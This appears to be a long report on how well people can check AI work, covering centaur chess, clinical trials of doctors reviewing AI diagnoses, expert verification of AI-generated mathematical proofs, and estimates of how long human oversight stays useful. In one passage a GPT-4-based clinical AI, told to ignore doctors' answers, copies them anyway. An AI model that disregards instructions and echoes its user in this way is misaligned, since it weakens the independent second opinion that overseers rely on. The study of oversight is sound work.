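The first experiment suggests that knowing how the players differ can matter more than being better at chess. The amateurs' win in 2005 fits this. So does a 2022 study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, which, according to Shoresh and Loewenstein, found no correspondence between people's results in ordinary chess tournaments and their results as centaurs.

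But subject knowledge still helps. The expert beat the trained manager in the least unequal team, and knowing a particular sacrifice well helped Edwards find the bishop move. The trained manager had also learned some chess. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and to pieces under attack than to safe ones. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that a centaur who knew no chess would probably fail.

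An institution may therefore need overseers who know the subject reasonably well and have studied a particular system's mistakes, rather than simply the most distinguished experts. What they learn about the system could quickly go out of date. Shoresh and Loewenstein trained each manager for specific team members and a specific opponent, and did not test it with others. If a vendor replaces its model every year, the overseers may have to learn each new model's weaknesses.

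The simulation included no people, and the managers could only choose between two moves. Real centaurs could also make an engine analyse a third.

### How chess differs from most work

Chess has fixed rules, and every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so centaurs could find out whether their interventions worked. Edwards could test a suspicion by playing the moves out on a computer. A manager who rejects an AI system's business plan may never learn whether it would have worked. Without such feedback, the checking lag could be much shorter than in chess, or people could keep intervening long after their changes started doing harm.

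Human checking might stay useful for longer in medicine or programming than in chess, because chess limits how much a better move can improve the result. A player can't do better than win, and against a sound defence even a better move may lead to a draw. A doctor or programmer who catches a rare error can make a real difference however good the system already is.

Correspondence players also have far more time than most overseers, such as the hospital's best radiologists, who have four minutes per scan. Edwards played 16 games in the 32nd final over about two years, with two powerful computers to help. If the games averaged 40 moves, he made 640 decisions, or fewer than one a day.

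## Trials and hospital records of doctors checking AI

Medical researchers can directly compare doctors, an AI system, and doctors who can see the system's answers by giving all three the same cases. Chess tournaments rarely compared a centaur (a human playing with an engine's help) with the same engine playing alone.

### Doctors who could see the AI's answers

In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One suggested explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to get good answers from the model.

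Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested that explanation with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a colleague. The doctor and the AI each analysed a case, then the system listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Seventy US doctors, just over half of them still in specialist training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis first, while the other 43 answered first and could then revise their answers. Two doctors marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing where each answer came from.

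| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did better with the AI's help, but their assisted scores were not significantly different from the AI's own score, so there is no evidence that their involvement improved on the AI's work. The AI's score came from only 30 responses, though, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit or harm from the doctors' involvement.

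The 75% is the average score of the 43 doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis. Some of their later rise to 82% may have come from looking at the case again, and the trial had no group that took a second look without AI. Everett and colleagues credit their redesign for the improvement on the 2024 trial, which used the same cases and scoring. But 32% of the participants in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

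The doctors' revisions mostly improved their answers. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first took about ten and a half minutes a case. Had they been checking the AI, that time would have produced no measurable gain.

The AI also tended to agree with the doctor, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to ignore the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases where it had seen those answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A second opinion is much less useful if it copies the first, because the two will then make the same mistakes.

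### A language model and two emergency doctors

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested newer OpenAI reasoning models from the o1 series. One experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. o1 and two senior doctors each listed possible diagnoses using what the record contained at three points in the patient's stay. Two other doctors graded the lists and could hardly ever tell which came from o1. The table shows how often each list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

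| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better doctor shrank from 12 percentage points when patients arrived to 3 when they were admitted. By then, hospital staff had examined and tested the patients and added much more information to their records.

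The gap was wider on five written cases about how to treat and manage patients. The median score was 34% for physicians with their usual resources, 41% for physicians with GPT-4, 42% for GPT-4 alone and 89% for o1-preview. OpenAI released o1-preview about 18 months after GPT-4, and in that time its models went from roughly matching assisted physicians to scoring more than twice as high, although five cases are too few to show how widely this holds. However, o1-preview had no significant lead at spotting the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

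Brodeur and colleagues did not test doctors working with o1, and o1's higher average doesn't show what doctors would have added. When patients arrived, o1 was right about 51 and wrong about 25, while the first doctor was right about 42. The doctor could have been right about all 25 patients that o1 missed, or about none of them, in which case the doctor would have had nothing to add.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release that said the model had outperformed doctors at emergency room decisions. The model had written second opinions from records and had not managed any patients. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 and o1, so a trial of current models would probably find a larger gap between the model and doctors on this kind of task.

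### The argument for AI without a doctor

In the *JAMA* opinion article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel and colleagues (2026) argue that doctors who correct AI will probably make its results worse. They say that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skill by relying on it. They claim that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together.

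*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' summary of an article, cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Internal medicine physicians scored 15.9% on some of the same cases. A Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 simulated consultations, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. Nearly all the evidence comes from written or simulated cases. Two of the four authors also have a commercial interest, as one runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

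*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* bases its claim about combining people and AI on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, many of them outside medicine. Combining the two improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The paper reports that, on average, combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone, which is a small difference, and 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

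Reviews of clinical studies have found similar results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which analysed 52 studies, found that doctors and AI together rarely outperformed both doctors alone and AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that people working with language models did not always outperform the models alone, and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

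These results fit the earlier calculations about checking, but they are averages over many ways for doctors and AI to work together. A doctor might still help by accepting the AI's answer by default and overruling it only when the patient has said something that isn't in the record.

### Breast screening

Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they accept that doctors and AI together do best because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. The strongest trial in that field is MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors. The trial randomised 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method.

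Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and spent 44% less effort on reading. They did not recall healthy women more often. Cancers found between screening rounds, which the radiologists may have missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76).

MASAI shows that AI can increase oversight capacity. With 44% less work per woman, the same radiologists could screen about 1.8 times as many women. But the trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers the radiologists helped to find, or whether they corrected more of the AI's errors than they added of their own.

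### When the AI is wrong

A checker matters most when the AI is wrong, which is also when its advice can mislead the checker. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists assessed mammograms after seeing categories suggested by AI, some of them deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | About 80% | About 20% |
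| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the AI's errors (*c*) and replaced 18% of its right answers with wrong ones (*f*). By the earlier formula for a competent overseer, their checking would improve the results only if the AI was wrong more than about 28% of the time. For inexperienced radiologists, *c* and *f* are both about 20%, so the AI would have to be wrong more than half the time, and hospitals are unlikely to buy such a system. These thresholds may be too pessimistic for ordinary screening, because choosing the exact category is harder than deciding whether a woman needs another test.

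Doctors can still miss AI errors after being trained in AI literacy. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians with this training scored 14 points lower when a language model's recommendations contained errors than when they were sound. The drop suggests a weakness in human checking, because a doctor who follows bad advice has failed to catch the error, whoever gave it. It doesn't prove that AI is especially misleading, or that "automation bias" is the right name for the effect, since bad advice from a colleague might have lowered scores just as much.

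Medical experience helps people resist wrong advice from AI. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions with help from an AI that explained its answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, reports that explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Orson Xu, the lead author, suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while beginners treat it as part of the evidence.

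If the two figures for lay people are both percentage points, the explanations helped on average as long as the AI was right more than about 62% of the time (21 / 34). With an AI that is right 95% of the time, lay people would gain about 11 points in accuracy by being so easily persuaded, but they would be almost useless as a check on the AI.

### Whether the doctor should answer first

Xu and colleagues found that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer before forming their own view. Even physicians did this, especially when the AI explained its answer. The obvious remedy is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

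Other studies seem to favour the opposite order. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* found larger benefits when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first.

Both findings make sense if the AI is usually right. The more doctors defer to it, the higher their average score, but the worse they do on the few cases it gets wrong. A hospital that wants the best results this year might therefore show doctors the AI's answer before asking for theirs. If it wants them to catch the AI's errors, it should ask for their answers first, though it will probably lose some accuracy. Asking first also gives it a record of what each doctor would have said unaided, which it needs to find out whose corrections help.

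A doctor could resist all wrong advice by ignoring the AI system entirely, so competent oversight also requires accepting advice that is right. According to epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which 75% of studies on algorithmic advice found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine even when it is right, which was strongest among experts. The senior doctors who are best at catching an AI system's errors may therefore also be the most likely to overrule it when it is right.

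### Two studies of deskilling

Doctors need to keep their own skills to form an independent view. The best-known evidence that AI erodes those skills comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who had begun using an AI tool that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy. In 1,443 colonoscopies performed without the tool, they found adenomas in 28.4% of those done before its introduction and 22.4% of those done afterwards.

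*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in a prospective trial in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
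| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 3,274 without AI |
| When the later unaided procedures took place | While the doctors used AI on other patients | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Unaided detection after AI | 22.4% | 30.0% |
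| Comparison group that never used AI | No | No |

Neither study has a strong design. The Polish doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the two periods, or may have chosen which patients to examine without the tool once they had it. Sánchez describes the result as a signal that needs testing. In Norway, the less experienced doctors saw older patients with more symptoms in the last phase, and three of the seven doctors performed 25 procedures or fewer. All seven were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

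The six experienced Norwegian doctors are the best match for the Polish group. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.3% before they used AI to 27.2% afterward. Allowing for chance, the true rate afterward could have been as low as about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss of several percentage points. Three of the six got worse and three got better. Each had used the tool in about 180 colonoscopies over a period of months, so the trial is weak evidence about the effects of using it for ten years.

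Timing could also explain the different results. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. In an earlier study by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes over a shorter distance when the tool was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to point something out. That habit could carry over to the next procedure without the tool and fade within weeks.

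A temporary loss of skill would still matter, because hospitals that adopt AI rarely stop using it. Their doctors, like the Polish group, check a tool they also rely on. But a temporary loss would be easier to deal with than a permanent one, because a hospital could schedule regular periods without AI to restore the doctors' skill and see whether it had slipped.

According to Pedersen and colleagues, a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed endoscopists for three years after they got an AI tool and found that detection without the tool did not decline. Doctors with high detection rates improved faster, while those with low rates did not. This study could not separate the tool's effect from ordinary improvement over three years, either.

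In Norway, less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients with the AI tool, up from 31.9% without it, but experienced doctors did no better with it. Pedersen and colleagues mention algorithm aversion as a possible reason.

### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If the specialist agrees, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the specialist overrules the tool, they have to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the tool is right.

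Agreeing with the AI is the safer choice for the doctor, so the rules discourage the corrections that are meant to make the arrangement safe. US, European and World Health Organization guidance all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who have little time and often can't see how the system reached its answer. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, also warns that this approach relies on people to review effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

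A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't detect some AI failures. Sánchez cites a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, its area under the curve was 0.63, which means that if we pick one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, it gives the first the higher risk score only 63% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Doctors using the system hadn't discovered this, because a single false alarm or missed case looks like bad luck. The hospital or the developer should look for such failures, since finding them takes the records of thousands of patients.

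The American Medical Association (AMA) insists on keeping doctors involved. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), AMA chief executive John Whyte doubts that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. The AMA's reasons include human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of the technology. Patients may well want a doctor for human connection even if the doctor makes the diagnosis slightly less accurate, so their preference isn't evidence that doctors catch AI's mistakes.

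Other arguments concern work the trials left out. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, replies to Emanuel and colleagues that decades of efforts to improve care quality are a reason for caution. Most of the studies here scored answers to written cases and did not follow patients to see whether they recovered. Payment and liability rules are also written on the assumption that a human is in charge, according to epocrates, and somebody has to perform physical procedures.

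Adam Rodman, a co-author of both the *Science* study and the trial of 70 doctors, doesn't think the results justify replacing doctors. He told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models are good at combining information a doctor has collected, but not at examining a patient, noticing hesitation in the patient's voice or telephoning other people who know the case. This fits the emergency room results, where the model's lead shrank as staff gathered more information. A doctor who collects that information improves the AI's answer, and may contribute more that way than by reviewing the answer afterwards.

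Rodman would have AI check doctors' work and warn them when they may be going wrong. Engines often did this kind of checking for correspondence chess players. Doctors would still have to decide whether each warning is right, but only in cases where they and the AI disagree.

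## How mathematicians and AI researchers checked AI work in 2026

In 2026, AI began to settle problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Mathematicians had no known answers to check this work against, whereas in most of the medical studies somebody already knew the right diagnosis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

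People can check results they could not have found, but checking them takes anywhere from a few minutes of calculation to a month of argument among leading physicists.

### Answers that a computer can test

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps defined by polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). Mathematicians use a map's derivatives to calculate its Jacobian determinant. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, found a map that meets the condition but that nothing can undo. Fortune (2026) reported that the news came on a Sunday afternoon and that others had verified the result by the next morning. Checking it only requires calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different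 points to the same place.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects unsolved problems of this kind, each with a program written to check any proposed solution. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Finding one is extremely hard, but a program can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. As with factoring, people could oversee any solver of such a problem indefinitely.

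### Nine mathematicians and the unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where *c* is a constant, so the exponent slowly approaches 1 as the grid grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, for some fixed ε > 0.

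The checkers had to follow the argument for the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, because nobody could confirm it by drawing the points and counting. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which the extra factor for n points is n^ε, with ε about 6 × 10^−38. An arrangement would need roughly 2^(1.6 × 10^37) points before that factor reached 2. The argument treats Erdős's grid as a simple number system and replaces it with a series of ever larger ones.

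Knowing the number theory in the AI's disproof was more useful for checking it than knowing the unit distance problem. Staff at OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, to check the disproof because he knew the number theory it used. Litt had little experience with the problem but soon convinced himself that the disproof was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist who had thought a little about the problem, wrote that he lacked the background to assess the disproof in detail.

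In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. This makes it harder to choose checkers in advance, because an institution might have to read a proof before it knows whom to ask about it.

People also improved the unit distance proof. The model had produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to make the text clearer. The model's construction relied on many prime numbers and a delicate balance between several quantities, but Will Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, wrote that the original proof was completely valid but that the human researchers had improved it significantly. The simpler version should be easier to check.

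Gowers and his research group have a rough measure of how hard a proof is to find:

difficulty = 2^k + t

Here *k* is the length, in bits, of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and *t* is the time the expert would need with those hints. The formula includes the first term because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible sets. Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needed fairly short hints, since much of the material was already in the literature. This may also explain why Litt could check it so quickly.

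Later proofs may take longer to check. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, told Scientific American that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians. A proof found that way could be long and tedious to read.

### What formal proof checking guarantees

With formal proof checking, people no longer have to follow every step of a proof themselves. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof as code for a program such as Lean, which checks that each step follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms, definitions and previously checked theorems. Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, and it checks every step equally strictly, however long the proof is.

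Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2). The formal statement should say that for every number *N* there is a larger number *p* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. If the author writes "or" instead of "and", the statement follows easily from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, but the twin prime conjecture would still be unproven.

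A person has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. They also have to check the code for added axioms and unproved steps, though Lean can list both. The amount of reading depends on the subject. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page paper by an OpenAI model that went part of the way to proving the Riemann hypothesis, six weeks before the full proof. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the Riemann zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's standard library, so a checker can read those nine lines instead of the whole paper.

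Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). No program can make that decision, and a solver could satisfy the wording of a problem without answering the question that interested mathematicians.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The paper on the Riemann hypothesis was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. They covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that the company had given to an unreleased model. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. In May, Gowers had been relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because he found it easier to imagine AI finding a counterexample than a proof. Most of the model's results in October were general proofs, and only 78, or 21%, were counterexamples.

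OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These 17 make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because people had had only four days to look.

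Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results on 10 October had complete Lean proofs. The Xena Project, which promotes formal proof, wrote in November that about 45% of the papers included computer-checkable code. Lean rejects a proof if a sign error breaks the argument, so such errors are mainly a risk in results without complete Lean proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Leech and colleagues also wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in the formal proofs matched the original problems.

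About 400 papers therefore needed human readers. At one working week per paper, one specialist would need nearly nine years to read them all. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, which may well be less than a specialist earns in a week. Adding readers from other fields wouldn't help much. Litt writes that so few people work in his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, that a lack of attention arguably holds back every problem in it.

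Papers that depend on each other are even harder to check. One of the 722 papers settles whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof is 62 pages long and uses two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 86%, so someone who had carefully read the 62 pages would still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

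### The committee on Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

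The proof was one of three major results in the announcement. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI gave each result to a team of outside experts, who were to verify the proof, write an explanation that people could follow, check whether it credited earlier work and decide how to release the material. The Nobel laureate David Gross chaired the five-member Yang–Mills team. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem, so he was unusually well placed to judge whether the theorem matched the problem.

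OpenAI's proof existed both as Lean code and as a 1,147-page text. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, considered the logic of the formal proof something for the computer to check. The hard question for them was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the code's definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and with OpenAI's informal proof.

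The committee found that the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, a problem Lean could not have detected. It wrote stronger tests and accepted the proof after the submission passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

None of the five had been able to prove the theorem, but their checking produced a better-established result than the one OpenAI had submitted. They were competent overseers in this report's sense, and the case is one of the clearest examples of a checking lag outside chess. Their checking depended on knowing what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, which is a different skill from proving things about it.

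The check also kept the proof from everyone else for weeks. On 5 November, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee, under pressure from mathematicians, hoped to publish the Lean code the following week and would leave the 1,147 pages until later. Lausson (2026) then reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the code came out on 10 November with part of the proof still missing.

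On 25 November Douglas and colleagues released the rest of what they had from OpenAI, marking each item as unassessed. They still thought a short, fixed delay was useful because it let readers see a result together with an account of what it established, but they did not think the group applying such a policy should also set it. Assessing one result had taken five leading specialists about a month, and Douglas and colleagues planned to recruit more experts for the remaining submissions.

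### Mistakes by the model and mistakes by the experts

Without a formal proof, even specialists can have trouble telling whether an AI's answer is correct. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not published. OpenAI at first thought six of its model's answers were probably correct, but accepted that one was wrong after other mathematicians examined it. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia solved six of the questions, according to a majority of the experts who assessed its answers, though the experts disagreed about one of the six.

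This resembles the earlier finding that mathematicians disagree about proofs whose gaps are open to interpretation. AI may make the problem worse because a language model can write a false step as fluently as a true one. Human authors often become vague where they are unsure, so readers know which steps to check.

The experts can also be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each typically taking a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3. The graders had first marked several of those answers wrong because they differed from the human solutions, which turned out to contain the errors.

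When a model is this accurate, a disagreement with the experts' answers may be the experts' mistake rather than the model's. Suppose the model gets 2 of 100 calculations wrong and the experts who wrote the answers get 6 wrong, all on different problems. A checker who compares the two sets will find eight disagreements, and the model will be right in six of them. If the checker always sides with the experts, the accepted results will contain six errors instead of the model's two. The comparison is still useful because it shows which eight calculations to redo.

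### Knowing that a result is true and understanding it

Mathematicians can learn from a Lean certificate that a theorem is true, but not why it is true or where else the idea might work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas behind all 372 results, they could use them to do many new things. He gives this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. Some of the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

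Bloom asks whether each AI proof has taught people something new about the problem. His answer for the unit distance result was a qualified yes. It showed that number theory is much more useful in this part of geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of Erdős's conjecture probably would have.

Understanding the mathematics also matters for oversight. Litt could judge the unit distance proof because he had learned the number theory it uses long before. If mathematicians accept results because a computer has checked them and stop learning the methods behind them, fewer people will be able to tell whether later formal statements express the intended claims. That would be a form of deskilling, but no one has yet measured whether it is happening.

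The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have already had to deal with papers whose authors may not understand them. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce such papers on important problems. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as each of the two previous editions received. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each paper would get about half as much attention.

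STOC's experimental rules allow both authors and reviewers to use AI. Each person may submit at most five papers, which protects reviewers' time. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, which gives authors a reason not to submit work they can't defend. Each submission also needs a video in which an author explains the work. The video tests whether the author understands the work more than whether the work is correct, since an author could clearly explain a proof that contains a sign error.

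### AI research without a proof checker

AI researchers have nothing like Lean for most of their work. They can test whether code runs or whether a newly trained model scores higher, but these tests may miss whatever the people who wrote them didn't think of.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without help. In October, the agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

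People can still add a lot at these rates. The radiologist in the earlier calculation improved the results as long as the machine was wrong more than about 3.2% of the time. OpenAI's agents failed at 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Many of those failures are probably obvious, such as when the agent gives up. But even if a researcher could dismiss 50 of every 54 failures at a glance, 4 of the remaining 50 results would be wrong, or 8%. That rate could quickly fall below 3.2% if the success rate keeps doubling every seven months, or if other developers are speeding up as METR estimates Anthropic is.

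Researchers also can't read everything the agents produce. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Leech and colleagues' very rough figures for the October manuscripts imply a price of $50 to $100 per million tokens (word fragments), so $2,400 would buy 24 to 48 million tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through about 160,000 tokens, less than 1% of the total. Most of the rest is intermediate work that nobody needs to read in full, but the researcher has to rely on the agent's summary to know which parts matter.

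Many programmers don't check all the AI-written code they use. In January 2026 Sonar, which sells code-checking tools and so has an interest in the answer, published a survey of more than 1,100 developers. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. The survey predates the agents in OpenAI's figures, and the share who check everything may have fallen since, because there is now more code to check.

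Automated tests can replace only part of this work. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR asked people who maintain software projects to review AI-written changes that had passed such tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The changes came from models released in 2024 and 2025, so today's agents may do better.

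There is often no test to run on a research plan, and even experienced researchers in the TASTE experiment disagreed about which plans were good.

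## An estimate of the time and checking capacity that remain

Human checking stops being useful once AI is far enough ahead of everyone who could check its work. An institution can run out of suitable checkers, or of hours for them to work, well before then.

### How long until AI passes the best people

The time left for human checking of a task is

time left = (*H* − *A*) / *r* + *L*

where *H* is the top performer's level, *A* is AI's level, *r* is how much AI gains a year and *L* is the checking lag. If AI is already above the top performer, the first term is zero and the lag has begun to run.

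The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put the top performer at 4.53 on its scale, but Epoch AI's index covers newer models, so the Lab's figure has to be converted before the levels can be compared. Two models that appear on both allow a rough conversion. GPT-5 scores 2.81 on the Lab's scale and 150 on Epoch AI's index, while Claude 3 Opus scores just over 1.54 and about 126.5. One point on the Lab's scale therefore equals about 18.5 index points, which puts the top performer at about 182 on the index.

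Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That score is 8 points below the top performer's. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, AI would pass the top performer in about seven months, in June 2027. But the record rose from 162.5 to 174 between June and November 2026, a rate of almost 28 points a year. At that rate, AI would need only three or four months, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that the new score is a single data point.

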